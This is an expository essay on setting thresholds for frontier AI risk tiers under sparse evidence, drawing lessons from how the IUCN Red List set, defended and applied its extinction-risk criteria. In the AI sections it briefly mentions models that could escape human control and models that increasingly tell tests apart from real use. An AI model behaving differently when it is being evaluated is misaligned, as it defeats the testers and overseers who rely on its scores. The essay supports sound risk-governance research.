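# Setting quantitative thresholds for frontier AI risk tiers when evidence is sparse

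## What risk tiers and thresholds are, and what makes one defensible

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Developers and governments worry that such models could help people build biological weapons or break into computer networks, or could escape human control. Nobody can measure these dangers directly by experiment, so developers and regulators sort models into *risk tiers*, grouping those they judge to pose a similar level of risk. They tie a set of responses to each tier, ranging from extra testing and tighter security to not releasing the model. A *threshold* is the value or description that separates one tier from the next.

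The practice spread after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable without adequate safeguards (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first set of these frameworks covers similar risks but uses different tiers. One developer, xAI, sets thresholds on scores in public benchmarks. A second company sorts its systems into "low risk", "risk identified" and "high risk", and a third has numbered levels with maximum security at level 4, so a model that one company rates "high" may not be rated "high" by another.

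### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Since the risk itself is out of sight, most thresholds rest on an *indicator*, something measurable that stands in for it.

A *compute threshold* sorts models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless its developer successfully contests the presumption. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists the resulting obligations, which include notifying the European Commission, evaluating the model and reporting incidents. Developers can forecast compute before training starts more easily than any other indicator, but it is a crude proxy for danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, warns that a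 compute threshold can miss a small model with harmful abilities and overload evaluators with large models that have none. Like the Forum, Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter.

A *capability threshold* is defined by what a model can do or help a person do. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a system that provides clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all build their frameworks on capability thresholds. Some developers define these thresholds by *uplift*, meaning how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task beyond what it would be without the model. Meta's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), defines its moderate and high tiers by uplift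 towards a threat scenario and reserves the critical tier for a model that would "uniquely enable" such a scenario.

A *risk threshold* is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. The clearest examples come from older industries. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulation treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, Koessler and colleagues can offer only a template, in which the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. In 2024, they found no company with clear limits that would supply values for X and Y.

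### From a measurement to a safeguard

A threshold is one part of a longer process. An *assessor*, the person or body that assigns models to tiers, measures an indicator, infers how much risk the model poses, chooses its tier and applies that tier's safeguards. Suppose a model does well on a test of laboratory virology. To infer the risk from this score, the assessor has to judge who would try to make a pathogen with the model's help, how far they would get without it and how many people they might harm. The tier then depends on the *acceptable risk*, the most risk that whoever sets the tiers will allow.

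*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, points out that capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. Other people may get more out of the model than the testers did, especially with new tools or better prompting methods. A model can therefore become more dangerous after release without being retrained. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes a reassuring score harder to trust.

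Inferring risk from capability is probably the weakest step. The same ability poses a different risk depending on how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are and whether they can get past the developer's protections. Caputo and colleagues think governments are better placed than companies to survey malicious groups, so the company that runs the tests may lack information it needs to interpret the results. Koessler and colleagues call current estimates of AI risk "highly unreliable". The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that experts who met at the AI Action Summit in Paris had trouble translating capability thresholds into risk thresholds.

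Drawing the line between tiers requires a different kind of judgement from estimating risk. At an expert meeting in November 2024, some participants wanted to separate the empirical question of how much risk a model poses from the normative choice of how much risk to tolerate (OECD, 2025). To illustrate such a choice, Caputo and colleagues imagine a regime that accepts an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one, but rejects a 95% chance of the minor harm and a 5% chance of the serious one. If the boundary sits at a constant product of probability and severity, the serious harm must weigh at least 17 times as much as the minor one (0.85 ÷ 0.05) and at most 95 times as much (0.95 ÷ 0.01). Even with exact probabilities, these four decisions leave the relative weight of the two harms uncertain by a factor of more than five.

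When an estimate straddles the line between two tiers, its classification depends on the assessor's *attitude to uncertainty*, meaning how far the assessor leans towards the worse end of the plausible evidence. Caputo and colleagues recommend safety buffers that keep borderline models out of the lower tier, with wider buffers where measurement is poor and for more severe tiers. Similarly, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, requires companies that sign it to define measurable tiers in terms of capabilities and add a safety margin. The margin has to allow for later gains in capability, tests that fail to draw out everything a model can do, and safeguards that people circumvent. The margin's size need only be "appropriate", so two companies with identical test results could both follow the code and reach opposite conclusions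 about whether the risk is acceptable.

They could also differ on how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code lets providers choose that level themselves. But it requires them to choose in advance, so that a company cannot relax its standard when a release is near.

The last link is between the tier and its safeguards. Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to build it. Under a risk budget, the developer chooses measures that lower the estimated risk enough, weighing the cost of each against how much it reduces the risk. Under the other approach, a regulator prescribes measures for each tier regardless of cost, which may suit a period when nobody can reliably say how much a given measure helps. Both approaches require knowing that the safeguards work. Attackers can currently remove or evade many of them, and the memo concludes that an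 extremely capable model might belong in the unacceptable tier whatever safeguards its developer adds.

### Where experts agree

The fullest evidence on what specialists want from thresholds is in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* by Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025). They invited 379 experts, most of them from the OECD's network of AI advisers and the rest AI researchers outside it, and 166 (43.8%) took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and the paper reports most results as mean scores.

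| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Thresholds should be verifiable by external actors | 1.56 |
| Thresholds should be justified | 1.42 |
| Thresholds should account for uncertainties | 1.38 |
| Thresholds should be quantitative or semi-quantitative | 0.62 |
| Capability thresholds should draw on threat models (accounts of how harm could come about) | 1.05 |
| Capability thresholds should draw on studies of human uplift | 0.61 |
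| Capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds | 0.54 |
| Risk thresholds should rest on expert opinion | 0.63 |
| Risk thresholds should rest on those of other industries | 0.61 |
| Risk thresholds should rest on cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| Risk thresholds should rest on the risks people accept in daily life | −0.02 |
| Compute thresholds should draw on scaling laws (formulas linking compute to performance) | 0.31 |

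Participants strongly supported justification in general but were lukewarm about nearly every specific way of justifying a number. For risk thresholds, three quite different methods scored within 0.04 of each other. Threat models received stronger support, though participants also agreed (1.06) that the field lacks agreed threat models for many risks.

The experts were unsure whether a threshold should be a number. When asked, 32.2% neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest neutral share in the survey. They were also unsure how many tiers to have, with 25.4% neutral on whether there should be more than two tiers of risk thresholds and 13.7% answering "I don't know" when asked whether there should be at least two tiers of compute thresholds. The mean response was exactly zero on whether crossing a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on release.

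Some of the disagreement was between sectors. Private-sector participants were close to neutral (−0.08) on deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, while everyone else leaned in favour (0.70). Koessler and colleagues recommend this approach, which means deciding how much risk is acceptable and then working out which capabilities would exceed it. Participants as a whole agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54), and they rejected the idea that companies alone should set them (−1.43).

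These figures deserve some caution. All questions were optional, and the number of answers fell from about 160 on the first question to about 113 on the last. Only about a fifth of participants came from the private sector, and nearly half lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool, so the questionnaire may have biased people towards wanting them. Key terms also vary across the field. For example, the survey included adequate safeguards in its definition of a capability threshold, while others treat safeguards as the response to crossing one. The answers are also two years old, but the disagreement appears to persist. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still finds a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" and safety practices that often fit poorly with established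 risk management.

### A comparison from conservation, and five questions

Conservation biology may be a closer model for setting AI thresholds with sparse evidence than aviation or nuclear power, the fields writers on the subject usually cite. Aviation regulators, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, can draw on empirical data and well-understood ways of failing, which AI assessors mostly lack. The Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) sorts species into tiers by extinction risk, and since 1994 it has used numerical criteria based on indicators such as population size and rate of decline. Extinction is severe and irreversible, and it happens at most once for any species. The data are often a handful of surveys of uneven quality, and many species have too little data to be assessed at all. Three decades of use have nonetheless produced a long record of how people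 chose, disputed and applied the numbers. No published study appears to have applied the Red List's methods to AI tiers, so the analogy needs to be justified case by case.

Five questions can be put to any threshold, whether for a species or for a model.

1. Why this number? Participants at the November 2024 meeting reported by the OECD compared thresholds to speed limits, which make sense where risk climbs steeply past a certain value. Where risk rises smoothly, the line is a convention. A convention can still be a good one, but it needs a different defence, for instance that it is easy to check or that it sorts cases into groups of a workable size.

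2. Would another assessor agree? External verification had the highest mean score in the whole survey, and a tier that depends on who does the sorting cannot offer it. Disagreement can come from different data, different readings of the same wording, or different attitudes to uncertainty, and each calls for its own remedy.

3. What happens when evidence is missing? The assessor can leave the model in the lower tier until someone proves danger, or can adopt a *precautionary default*, a rule that assigns the more protective tier when the evidence cannot settle the matter. The Red List has another option, the label *Data Deficient*, for species with too little information to judge their extinction risk.

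4. What does each kind of error cost? Too low a tier may leave a dangerous model without safeguards. Too high a tier costs money and delays uses that would have helped people, and Caputo and colleagues admit that such benefits are even harder to estimate than the risks. If the first error is much worse, the line should sit on the cautious side, but without some idea of how much worse, that argument would support almost any line.

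5. How is the line revised? A fixed number ages as the technology moves. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's chapter warned that the $10^{25}$ line, which caught a handful of models when the AI Act passed, could catch hundreds within a few years. Revision carries its own danger when the body that moves the line also wants to release the model. The code's answer is to have companies reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and to record in a changelog how and why they changed them.

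## How the Red List set its numbers and answered the charge of arbitrariness

IUCN has listed species at risk of extinction since the early 1960s. For almost 30 years its specialists matched each species to a qualitative description of a category, so the result depended heavily on their judgement. Governments and planners increasingly used the lists during the 1980s. *Quantification of extinction risk* (Mace, Collar and colleagues, 2008) says this stimulated work on quantitative criteria.

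### From descriptions to numbers

In 1987 IUCN's Species Survival Commission, its network of species specialists, put Georgina Mace of the Zoological Society of London in charge of designing a new system. Mace and the biologist Russell Lande published a first proposal, intended mainly for vertebrates, in 1991. They defined three categories directly by the probability of extinction, with higher probabilities over shorter periods for the more serious ones. Since hardly anyone knows that probability for a real species, they added indicators that roughly corresponded to it, such as population size, fragmentation and rate of decline.

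The fullest account of the next steps is *Background to IUCN's system for classifying threatened species* (CITES, 2000), which IUCN wrote for committees of CITES, the treaty on wildlife trade. At workshops in November 1992, specialists drafted separate criteria for higher vertebrates, lower vertebrates, invertebrates and plants. A drafting group of eight found so much overlap that it merged them into one set for all species. In June 1993 the group published its draft in the journal sent to all 7,000 members of the commission. By the end of August it had received more than 70 letters and trial results for over 500 species, from orchids and cacti to dragonflies, crocodiles and goats. IUCN's council adopted a revised version in late 1994.

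The new criteria soon produced results that fisheries scientists disputed. The 1996 Red List classed Atlantic cod, southern bluefin tuna and Atlantic halibut as threatened, and Dulvy and colleagues (2005) describe a controversy over whether methods developed for mammals and birds suit exploited marine species. Fishery managers often deliberately reduce a stock to the density at which it is most productive, then try to hold it there. Such a planned decline could cross a Red List threshold while a very large number of fish remained. Specialists discussed the problem at a three-day workshop in London in spring 1996, and Hudson and Mace edited its report, *Marine fish and the IUCN red list of threatened animals* (1996). The World Conservation Congress ordered a review of the criteria that year.

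IUCN's drafters conceded in the CITES paper that the list would temporarily include some fished species that were not in real danger. They preferred to base listings on the data on decline, and expected these species to come off the list once their numbers steadied. Other critics objected that a species reduced to a fraction of its former numbers would leave the list as soon as it stopped declining.

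IUCN adopted the revised criteria in February 2000 and published them in 2001. The review raised the lowest threshold for population decline from 20% to 30% and introduced higher thresholds for declines whose causes are reversible, understood and have ended. A stock that fell by 45% over three generations and then held steady would have been Vulnerable under the 1994 criteria. Under the 2001 criteria, its decline is too small for any threatened category, provided the assessor accepts that the cause has ended.

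### The five criteria

The criteria in the table come from *IUCN Red List Categories and Criteria* (IUCN, 2012), which reprints the 2001 rules. *Extent of occurrence* is the area inside the shortest boundary around all the sites where a species lives, and *area of occupancy* is the part of that area the species occupies. *Mature individuals* are those capable of reproducing. A *generation* is the average age of the parents of newborns. Assessors measure declines under criterion A over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. The longer period also applies wherever the table gives both years and generations, and no forecast runs beyond 100 years.

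| Criterion | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically Endangered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: past population decline, causes reversible, understood and over | at least 50% | at least 70% | at least 90% |
| A2–A4: other population declines, past, future or both | at least 30% | at least 50% | at least 80% |
| B1: extent of occurrence* | under 20,000 km² | under 5,000 km² | under 100 km² |
| B2: area of occupancy* | under 2,000 km² | under 500 km² | under 10 km² |
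| C: mature individuals, with a continuing decline that meets C1 or C2 | under 10,000 | under 2,500 | under 250 |
| C1: rate of that decline | 10% in 10 years or 3 generations | 20% in 5 years or 2 generations | 25% in 3 years or 1 generation |
| C2: largest subpopulation† | at most 1,000 | at most 250 | at most 50 |
| D: mature individuals, no decline needed | under 1,000 | under 250 | under 50 |
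| D2: tiny range and a plausible sudden threat | typically under 20 km² or at most 5 locations | none | none |
| E: probability of extinction | at least 10% in 100 years | at least 20% in 20 years or 5 generations | at least 50% in 10 years or 3 generations |

\* Criterion B also requires two of three signs of danger: severe fragmentation or few locations (at most 10, 5 or 1 for the three categories), continuing decline, and extreme fluctuations.

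† Species can also meet C2 through extreme fluctuations, or by having all or nearly all mature individuals in one subpopulation (100%, 95% or 90%).

By 2025 assessors had applied the system to 172,620 species and classed 48,646 of them, or 28%, as threatened, meaning Vulnerable or worse.

### Where the numbers came from

Population theory influenced criteria C and D the most. In a small population, inbreeding brings out harmful genes. In theory, a population needs an "effective" size of at least 50 to keep its genetic variability over hundreds of years. Effective size discounts animals that contribute little to the next generation, and it is usually only 10–20% of the actual number. A real population therefore needs 250 to 500 individuals, and criterion C sets its Critically Endangered threshold at 250. This threshold matches the theory only loosely, because assessors count only mature individuals,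 and that count is already closer to effective size than a full headcount would be.

Criterion D covers populations so small that chance alone could wipe them out, through a run of deaths or a generation with too few females. Such events matter little in populations above about 100 individuals, but the drafters set the Endangered and Vulnerable thresholds at 250 and 1,000 because the life history and behaviour of some species amplify the effect. In the CITES paper, they cite later work by Lande, which warns that critical population sizes derived from theory are more useful for comparing the importance of different dangers than as actual thresholds.

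For criterion B the drafters had no comparable theory, since the same area may hold a few dozen animals of one species and millions of another. They set the area thresholds by trial and error, with specialists testing candidate values on species they knew. In every category, they set the threshold for area of occupancy at a tenth of the threshold for extent of occurrence. Because many species have lived safely in small ranges for a very long time, the drafters required two signs of danger besides a small range.

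Practical limits on measurement shaped criterion A, which covers population decline. IUCN (2024) explains in its *Guidelines for Using the IUCN Red List Categories and Criteria* that the highest threshold is 90% because a species might go extinct before reaching one much closer to 100%. The lowest threshold was raised to 30% to separate real declines from ordinary fluctuations, and the drafters spaced the others roughly evenly between the two. Declines are measured over at least ten years because changes over shorter periods are hard to measure.

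IUCN also wanted species listed as Endangered under different criteria to face about the same risk. Its 2012 text describes the levels as set independently "but against a common standard". The obvious candidate was the probability of extinction, which Mace and Lande had used to define the categories, but the drafters could not show that a given decline or range size corresponded to a given probability. They therefore stopped using the probabilities to define the categories and made them one of five criteria, criterion E. According to the CITES paper, extinctions in each category are expected to broadly match the figures in criterion E, but nobody can show that they will. The drafters relied on expert judgement to calibrate the criteria.

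### What was plainly a choice

The figures in criterion E come almost unchanged from Mace and Lande. To compare them, suppose that a species faces the same risk $h$ every year. Its probability of extinction within $t$ years is then

$$p = 1-(1-h)^t.$$

For a species with short generations, the Vulnerable threshold corresponds to an annual extinction risk of about 0.1%, the Endangered threshold to 1.1% and the Critically Endangered threshold to 6.7%. The annual risk therefore rises roughly tenfold at the first step and sixfold at the second. There is no biological reason for these multiples, or for starting at 10% in a century instead of 5% or 20%. Mace and Lande originally used five years for the top category, but the drafters thought this too short to fit with the other criteria and changed it to ten, which lowered the implied annual risk from 12.9% to 6.7%.

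The drafters also had to decide how to treat species that are naturally rare but stable. Such species are more exposed to a sudden disaster than common ones, yet many would probably survive for thousands of years, and including them all would greatly lengthen the list. The drafters changed their minds several times. An early version had a separate category, "Susceptible", while the final version has only criterion D2, which can make a species Vulnerable but nothing higher. They thought precaution could justify listing these species at a relatively low level of risk but not at higher ones.

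IUCN now defends the thresholds largely by their usefulness. In its 2024 guidelines, it rejects the word "arbitrary" but accepts "subjective", because extinction risk is continuous and someone has to decide where to divide it into categories. It proposes judging the categories by whether they are informative. Conservationists would learn little from the list if nearly every species were Critically Endangered, or almost none, and in the groups that IUCN has assessed fully, the share in each category is neither negligible nor overwhelming. This is a good argument against extreme thresholds, but it gives no reason to prefer 30% to 25% or 35%, and it doesn't show whether species in the same category face the same risk.

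### Why one criterion is enough

A species belongs in a threatened category if it meets any one of the five criteria. This rule follows from using a single set of criteria for all life except micro-organisms. A whale ranges too widely ever to qualify under criterion B, which covers geographic range, even if only a few remain. An insect with millions of individuals on one shrinking patch of forest may never qualify by population size. If a species had to meet several criteria, some could go extinct without ever qualifying as threatened.

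The Red List also lets a species qualify under a single criterion because data are often missing. Specialists can often map a rodent's range when nobody has counted the animals. In the 1996 list, 911 of roughly 1,100 threatened mammals and 524 of a similar number of birds qualified under only one criterion. For most of those mammals, it was B or A. A rule requiring two criteria would have removed most of the mammals, often because nobody had the data to test a second one. Criterion E contributed to only nine mammal listings, never as the sole basis, and to no bird listings.

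When the criteria point to different categories, assessors list the species in the highest-risk one. IUCN compares this to an emergency room, where doctors treat a patient's worst symptom rather than averaging it with the healthy signs. Averaging would make a species with a large range and a collapsing population look fairly safe. Assessors must move a species to a higher category without delay, but can move it to a lower one only after it has stayed below the higher category's thresholds for five years, unless the original listing was a mistake.

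Listing a species when it meets any one criterion produces more false alarms. Suppose that each of four criteria wrongly flags 5% of safe species, and that these errors are independent. A safe species then has a $1-0.95^4$, or 18.5%, chance of being flagged by at least one criterion. Errors overlap in practice, so the real figure would be lower, but adding criteria can only raise it. IUCN accepts the extra false alarms in its guidelines and considers them reasonable when an assessor may have data for only one or two criteria and could easily miss a species in danger.

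### The charge of arbitrariness

IUCN acknowledges in its official criteria that it set the numbers at levels generally judged appropriate, "even if no formal justification for these values exists". Criterion B came from trial and error, and criterion E from a judgement about which probabilities matter. The more damaging charge is that the criteria contradict one another, so that a single category covers very different risks.

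The contradiction between criteria A and E is clearest when a population is large. Suppose a species halves every three generations, which just meets criterion A's Endangered threshold for most declines. Under criterion E, an Endangered species should have at least a 20% chance of extinction within five generations. But a population of a billion fish declining at this rate would still number about 315 million after five generations. The probability of extinction depends heavily on the starting population, which is not part of criterion A.

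Fisheries researchers raised this objection over southern bluefin tuna in the late 1990s, and Hakoyama (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk*, has since put it in its sharpest form. In Hakoyama's model the logarithm of population size drifts by an average of $\mu$ a year, with random variation of variance $\sigma^2$ a year. If the population starts at $n_0$ and counts as extinct at $n_e$, the distance it has to fall is $x_d=\ln(n_0/n_e)$. Over $t$ years the random variation has a standard deviation of $s=\sigma\sqrt t$. In units of $s$, the distance is $a=x_d/s$ and the average drift is $m=\mu t/s$. The probability of extinction by time $t$ is then

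$$G(t)=\Phi(-a-m)+e^{-2am}\,\Phi(m-a),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Proportional decline depends only on $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The distance $x_d$ affects $G$ alone, and a larger distance always makes extinction less likely.

Hakoyama applied the model to the Japanese eel, which is Endangered under criterion A, using Japanese catch records from 1957 to 2020 for young eels and for older eels caught inland. The inland series falls by about 6% a year, or 78% over three generations, well past the 50% threshold for Endangered. On a logarithmic scale, the population starts 12.6 units above extinction, and the trend lowers it by 5.9 units in a century. To go extinct in that time, it would have to fall another 6.7 units by chance, which is more than five standard deviations. The model puts the probability at about 4 in 100 million, with an upper confidence limit of 0.4%, far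 below the 10% that criterion E requires even for Vulnerable. For young eels the estimate is even lower, around $3\times10^{-22}$.

These probabilities are too small to take literally, because the chance that the model is wrong in some important way is far greater. The model leaves out rare catastrophes and the special difficulties of very small populations, and catch records are an imperfect guide to how many eels there are. The Japan Fisheries Agency, which has an interest in the answer, funded the work. Still, the conclusion held up in Hakoyama's checks on trends in fishing effort and on the scale of the population. Hakoyama warns that false alarms could divert conservation effort from species in greater danger, and expects the problem to be common among large marine populations.

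### The defenders' replies

The drafters knew about the mismatch and had a reason for accepting it. The halving example assumes that a species loses the same share of its population in each generation. If it instead loses the same number of individuals each generation, a species that has lost half its population in three generations will lose the rest in the next three, within the five generations of criterion E. One that has lost 80% has less than a generation left. On this assumption, the thresholds for Endangered and Critically Endangered in criteria A and E are quite consistent.

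The right assumption depends on whether the pressure eases as a species becomes rare. It may ease if hunters give up once animals are hard to find. It may also grow, such as when rarity raises the price of horn or ivory. The CITES paper cites accelerating losses among African elephants and black rhinos, although these losses slowed once numbers were very low. The drafters chose thresholds for species whose percentage losses grow over time, knowing that these thresholds would mislead for species whose losses were steady or slowing. So the dispute over tuna and eels is largely about how fished populations decline, which biologists can investigate. The dispute also suggests that a threshold on a trend needs a stated assumption about how the trend will continue.

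The drafters' other reply is weaker. They argued that comparing criteria A and E for one species is irrelevant because a category describes a group of species and doesn't predict exactly what will happen to any one of them. More of the species in a higher category should go extinct, and sooner. This reply can account for an occasional species whose risk doesn't match its category. But if criterion A overstates the risk for large marine populations as a class, as Hakoyama argues, the mismatches are systematic and the category combines two groups with very different risks of extinction.

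IUCN adds that criteria A to D ought to be more cautious than E, because assessors apply them with partial data, while a proper analysis under E uses everything known about a population. Studies have reached different conclusions on whether they are more cautious. IUCN also has reasons to distrust the extinction probabilities calculated under E. Extinction models tend to use favourable values where data are missing, and a plausible change in a single input, such as the frequency of catastrophes, can move a species to another category.

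Mace and colleagues (2008) gave the fullest account of the biology behind the criteria, including why they measure time in generations. Some critics would prefer a fixed period for every species. In *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (2026), Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues reply that any species can decline quickly, but one with long generations recovers slowly, so a fixed number of years would understate its risk. They trace this argument to the 2008 paper.

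### Tests on simulated species

Akçakaya and colleagues, many of whom helped to build or run the Red List, offer five lines of evidence that it reflects extinction risk. The long consultation and the basis in population theory are reasons to expect it to work, and the other three are tests. Red List categories agree fairly well with those of other extinction-risk systems and with fisheries assessments, though Akçakaya and colleagues do not consider this conclusive. Researchers have also applied the criteria to evidence from before known extinctions. The passenger pigeon would have qualified as threatened long before it vanished from the wild at the end of the nineteenth century, and in a study of extinct species and their surviving relatives, the criteria classified most species correctly.

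The most informative tests use simulated species. Researchers build a realistic population model and, early in the simulation, work out the Red List category from what an assessor could observe at that point, such as population size, recent decline and number of subpopulations. They then continue the simulation to see whether the species goes extinct. Two such studies, from 2014 and 2015, found that the criteria identified species as threatened long before they went extinct. Other studies found that classifications under criterion A were robust even with very uncertain data.

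In a simulation the researcher knows the outcome and nobody intervenes to save the species. The results are good evidence that the criteria as a whole give early warning, but weaker evidence for the particular numbers, since somewhat different thresholds might have done as well. The models also draw on much the same population theory as the criteria. Akçakaya and colleagues report how well the criteria flagged species that were going to die out, but not how many surviving species the criteria also flagged, which is the error at issue in the marine dispute.

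### Why survival cannot refute a listing

The Red List's categories are probabilistic, which makes them hard to check by waiting to see which listed species go extinct. If 100 species each have a 10% chance of extinction within a century, about 90 should survive, so the survival of any one is little evidence about whether its category was right. In principle, assessors could instead count extinctions across a whole category.

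The deeper obstacle is that a listing can change the outcome. Governments may ban hunting or protect habitat because a species is listed, and the species may survive as a result. IUCN's drafters called such a listing a "self-denying prophecy". The Mauritius kestrel's known population grew from eight pairs in 1987–88 to between 56 and 68 pairs by 1994, and IUCN moved it from Critically Endangered to Endangered. The guidelines attribute this increase to a ban on hunting. The recovery does not show that the original category was wrong, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the protection. Counting across many species does not help either, since the species in the highest categories may receive the most protection.

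Experience alone is more likely to reveal thresholds that are too lax than ones that are too strict. If a species in the lowest category died out soon after its assessment, without any new threat, that would count against the assessment. False alarms are much harder to expose. The same would apply to AI models. If a developer adds safeguards because of a model's tier and no disaster follows, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have been dangerous. Tests that do not depend on the tier's consequences, like those on simulated species, would avoid this problem, but they require a credible model of how the harm comes about. AI assessors have much less to base such a model on than population biologists do.

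### Fixed thresholds and changing guidance

IUCN has not changed a threshold since 2001. It wants changes of category to reflect changes in a species' situation, and shifting criteria would make those harder to identify. Many national lists also depend on the same numbers. For every change of category, assessors must record whether it is genuine. Suppose a species goes from 150 known individuals to 400, but 200 of these belong to a stable group that nobody had found before. The species moves from Endangered to Vulnerable, but the assessor must attribute the move to better information, because the original group's growth from 150 to 200 would not have been enough to change the category.

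IUCN has updated its guidance on applying the thresholds 16 times since 2001. The updates have specified how to map a range, how to calculate declines in populations that fluctuate widely, and how to project the effects of climate change. Such details can matter as much as the thresholds. For example, a species that lives at three scattered points has an area of occupancy of 12 km² when mapped on a grid of 2 km squares, as the guidelines recommend, which is too large for Critically Endangered. With 1 km squares, the area is 3 km², which is under the limit of 10 km². The drafters complained in 2000 that critics had examined the numerical thresholds far more closely than the definitions, which the drafters considered more important.

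A new criterion, a new threshold or a substantial change to a definition has to meet a higher standard. Akçakaya and colleagues list six conditions:

1. Theory and data must both link the proposed measure to the probability of extinction over 10 to 100 years.
2. Researchers must establish that link without using existing Red List categories as their evidence of risk.
3. They must count both kinds of error, the endangered species missed and the safe species flagged.
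4. The change must reduce uncertainty or move some species to a higher category.
5. The measure must apply to most kinds of organism and be practical for several groups.
6. The overall level of risk in each category must stay roughly constant, so that trends remain comparable.

They know of no published proposal for a major change that meets all six. These are sensible protections against casual revision, but they set a standard for new criteria that IUCN did not apply to the existing thresholds. Nobody had demonstrated a statistical link between the range sizes in criterion B and the probability of extinction before IUCN adopted them. A new criterion also cannot correct a false alarm, because a species is assigned the highest category that any criterion gives it, so adding one can only raise the species' category or leave it unchanged. To lower the Japanese eel's category, IUCN would have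 to change criterion A or the rule that meeting one criterion is enough.

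## Whether different Red List assessors reach the same category

Assessors need a value to compare with a fixed threshold before they can assign a species to a category. Two assessors can apply criterion A correctly and still disagree if one estimates a population decline of 45% (Vulnerable) and the other 55% (Endangered).

### What the criteria leave to the assessor

Members of IUCN's specialist network and its partner organisations carry out most assessments, but any trained person may submit one, according to *IUCN Red List* (2018), a briefing by the conservation charity Synchronicity Earth. Assessors seldom have a full count of a species, so they estimate its population, range and rate of decline from partial surveys, satellite images of its habitat or trade figures.

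Assessors must also interpret the terms in the criteria. Suppose that 600 adult animals live in 60 packs and that only one pair in each pack breeds. IUCN's count of mature individuals excludes adults whose social position keeps them from breeding, which leaves 120. Under criterion D, a population of 600 mature individuals would be Vulnerable and one of 120 would be Endangered, so the category depends on whether the assessor believes that social position keeps the other adults from breeding.

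"Location" is harder still. It means an area in which a single threatening event could quickly affect every individual present, so the number of locations depends on the threat as well as on where the species lives. A plant that grows on six islands has one location if the main threat is a cyclone that could hit all six, but six locations if the main threat is goats that people would have to bring to each island separately. Under criterion B, one location is few enough for Critically Endangered, while six is few enough only for Vulnerable.

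Akçakaya and colleagues argue that a single set of thresholds can cover species with very different life histories only if assessors adapt terms such as "mature individual" to each group. IUCN's guidelines contain nearly 40 pages of definitions, including separate passages on how to count mature individuals among colonial organisms, fishes, sex-changing species and trees.

### What happens when assessors have the same evidence

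Keith, McCarthy and colleagues (2004), in *Protocol for listing threatened species can forecast extinction*, tested the Red List criteria and other ranking systems on species whose fate they already knew. They used 18 pairs of related bird or mammal species, each with one extinct and one surviving member. Eight assessors classified the species from evidence that predated both the extinctions and the Red List. If the criteria track risk, the extinct species should rank as more threatened than its surviving relative.

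Individual assessors varied substantially in accuracy. Accuracy improved when the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the estimates and combined several assessors' judgements. The rankings then matched the outcome in 70–80% of pairs and contradicted it in 10–20%. Out of 18 pairs, that is about 13 or 14 right and two or three wrong, with the rest presumably tied. Random guessing would get at least 13 out of 16 right only about 1% of the time.

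So the criteria carry information about extinction, at least when applied carefully. But the test was coarse, since an assessor could rank a pair of species correctly while placing both a category too high. Keith and colleagues also found that the systems performed about as well as subjective judgement. The criteria's advantage may therefore be that they record which estimate led to which category, more than that they are accurate. Akçakaya and colleagues attribute the variation between assessors to different interpretations of the same evidence.

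Regan, Burgman and colleagues (2005), in *The Consistency of Extinction Risk Classification Protocols*, measured this disagreement more directly. They gave 18 assessors identical information on 13 species and asked them to estimate every value required by three classification systems: the Red List, the conservation organisation NatureServe's system, and the Florida wildlife commission's system. Under all three, the results for several species ranged from low risk to high risk depending on the assessor.

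Assessors tended to agree on which species belonged in the highest category (50–70%), but agreed less on the lowest (20–40%) and poorly on the categories in between. Some of this is expected, because an assessor can rank a species in the middle of the scale too high or too low, but can only rank one at the top too low. The disagreement still matters because the boundary between Vulnerable and Endangered falls where assessors agreed least.

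Regan and colleagues also found the match between the three systems unpredictable. Yet Akçakaya and colleagues report fairly good agreement between systems, based on three studies that include this one. Both findings could be true, since systems can agree on average across many species even when assessors differ widely on any one of them. But a user who looks up a single species sees only one assessment.

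Both experiments are more than 20 years old, and IUCN has added much of its guidance since then. The 2026 review by Akçakaya and colleagues still relies on those experiments, so there is little direct evidence on whether assessors now agree more often. A similar experiment on AI tiers would be easy to design. Several teams would receive the same test results for a dozen models and independently assign each model to a tier.

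### Fences, natural ranges and hybrids

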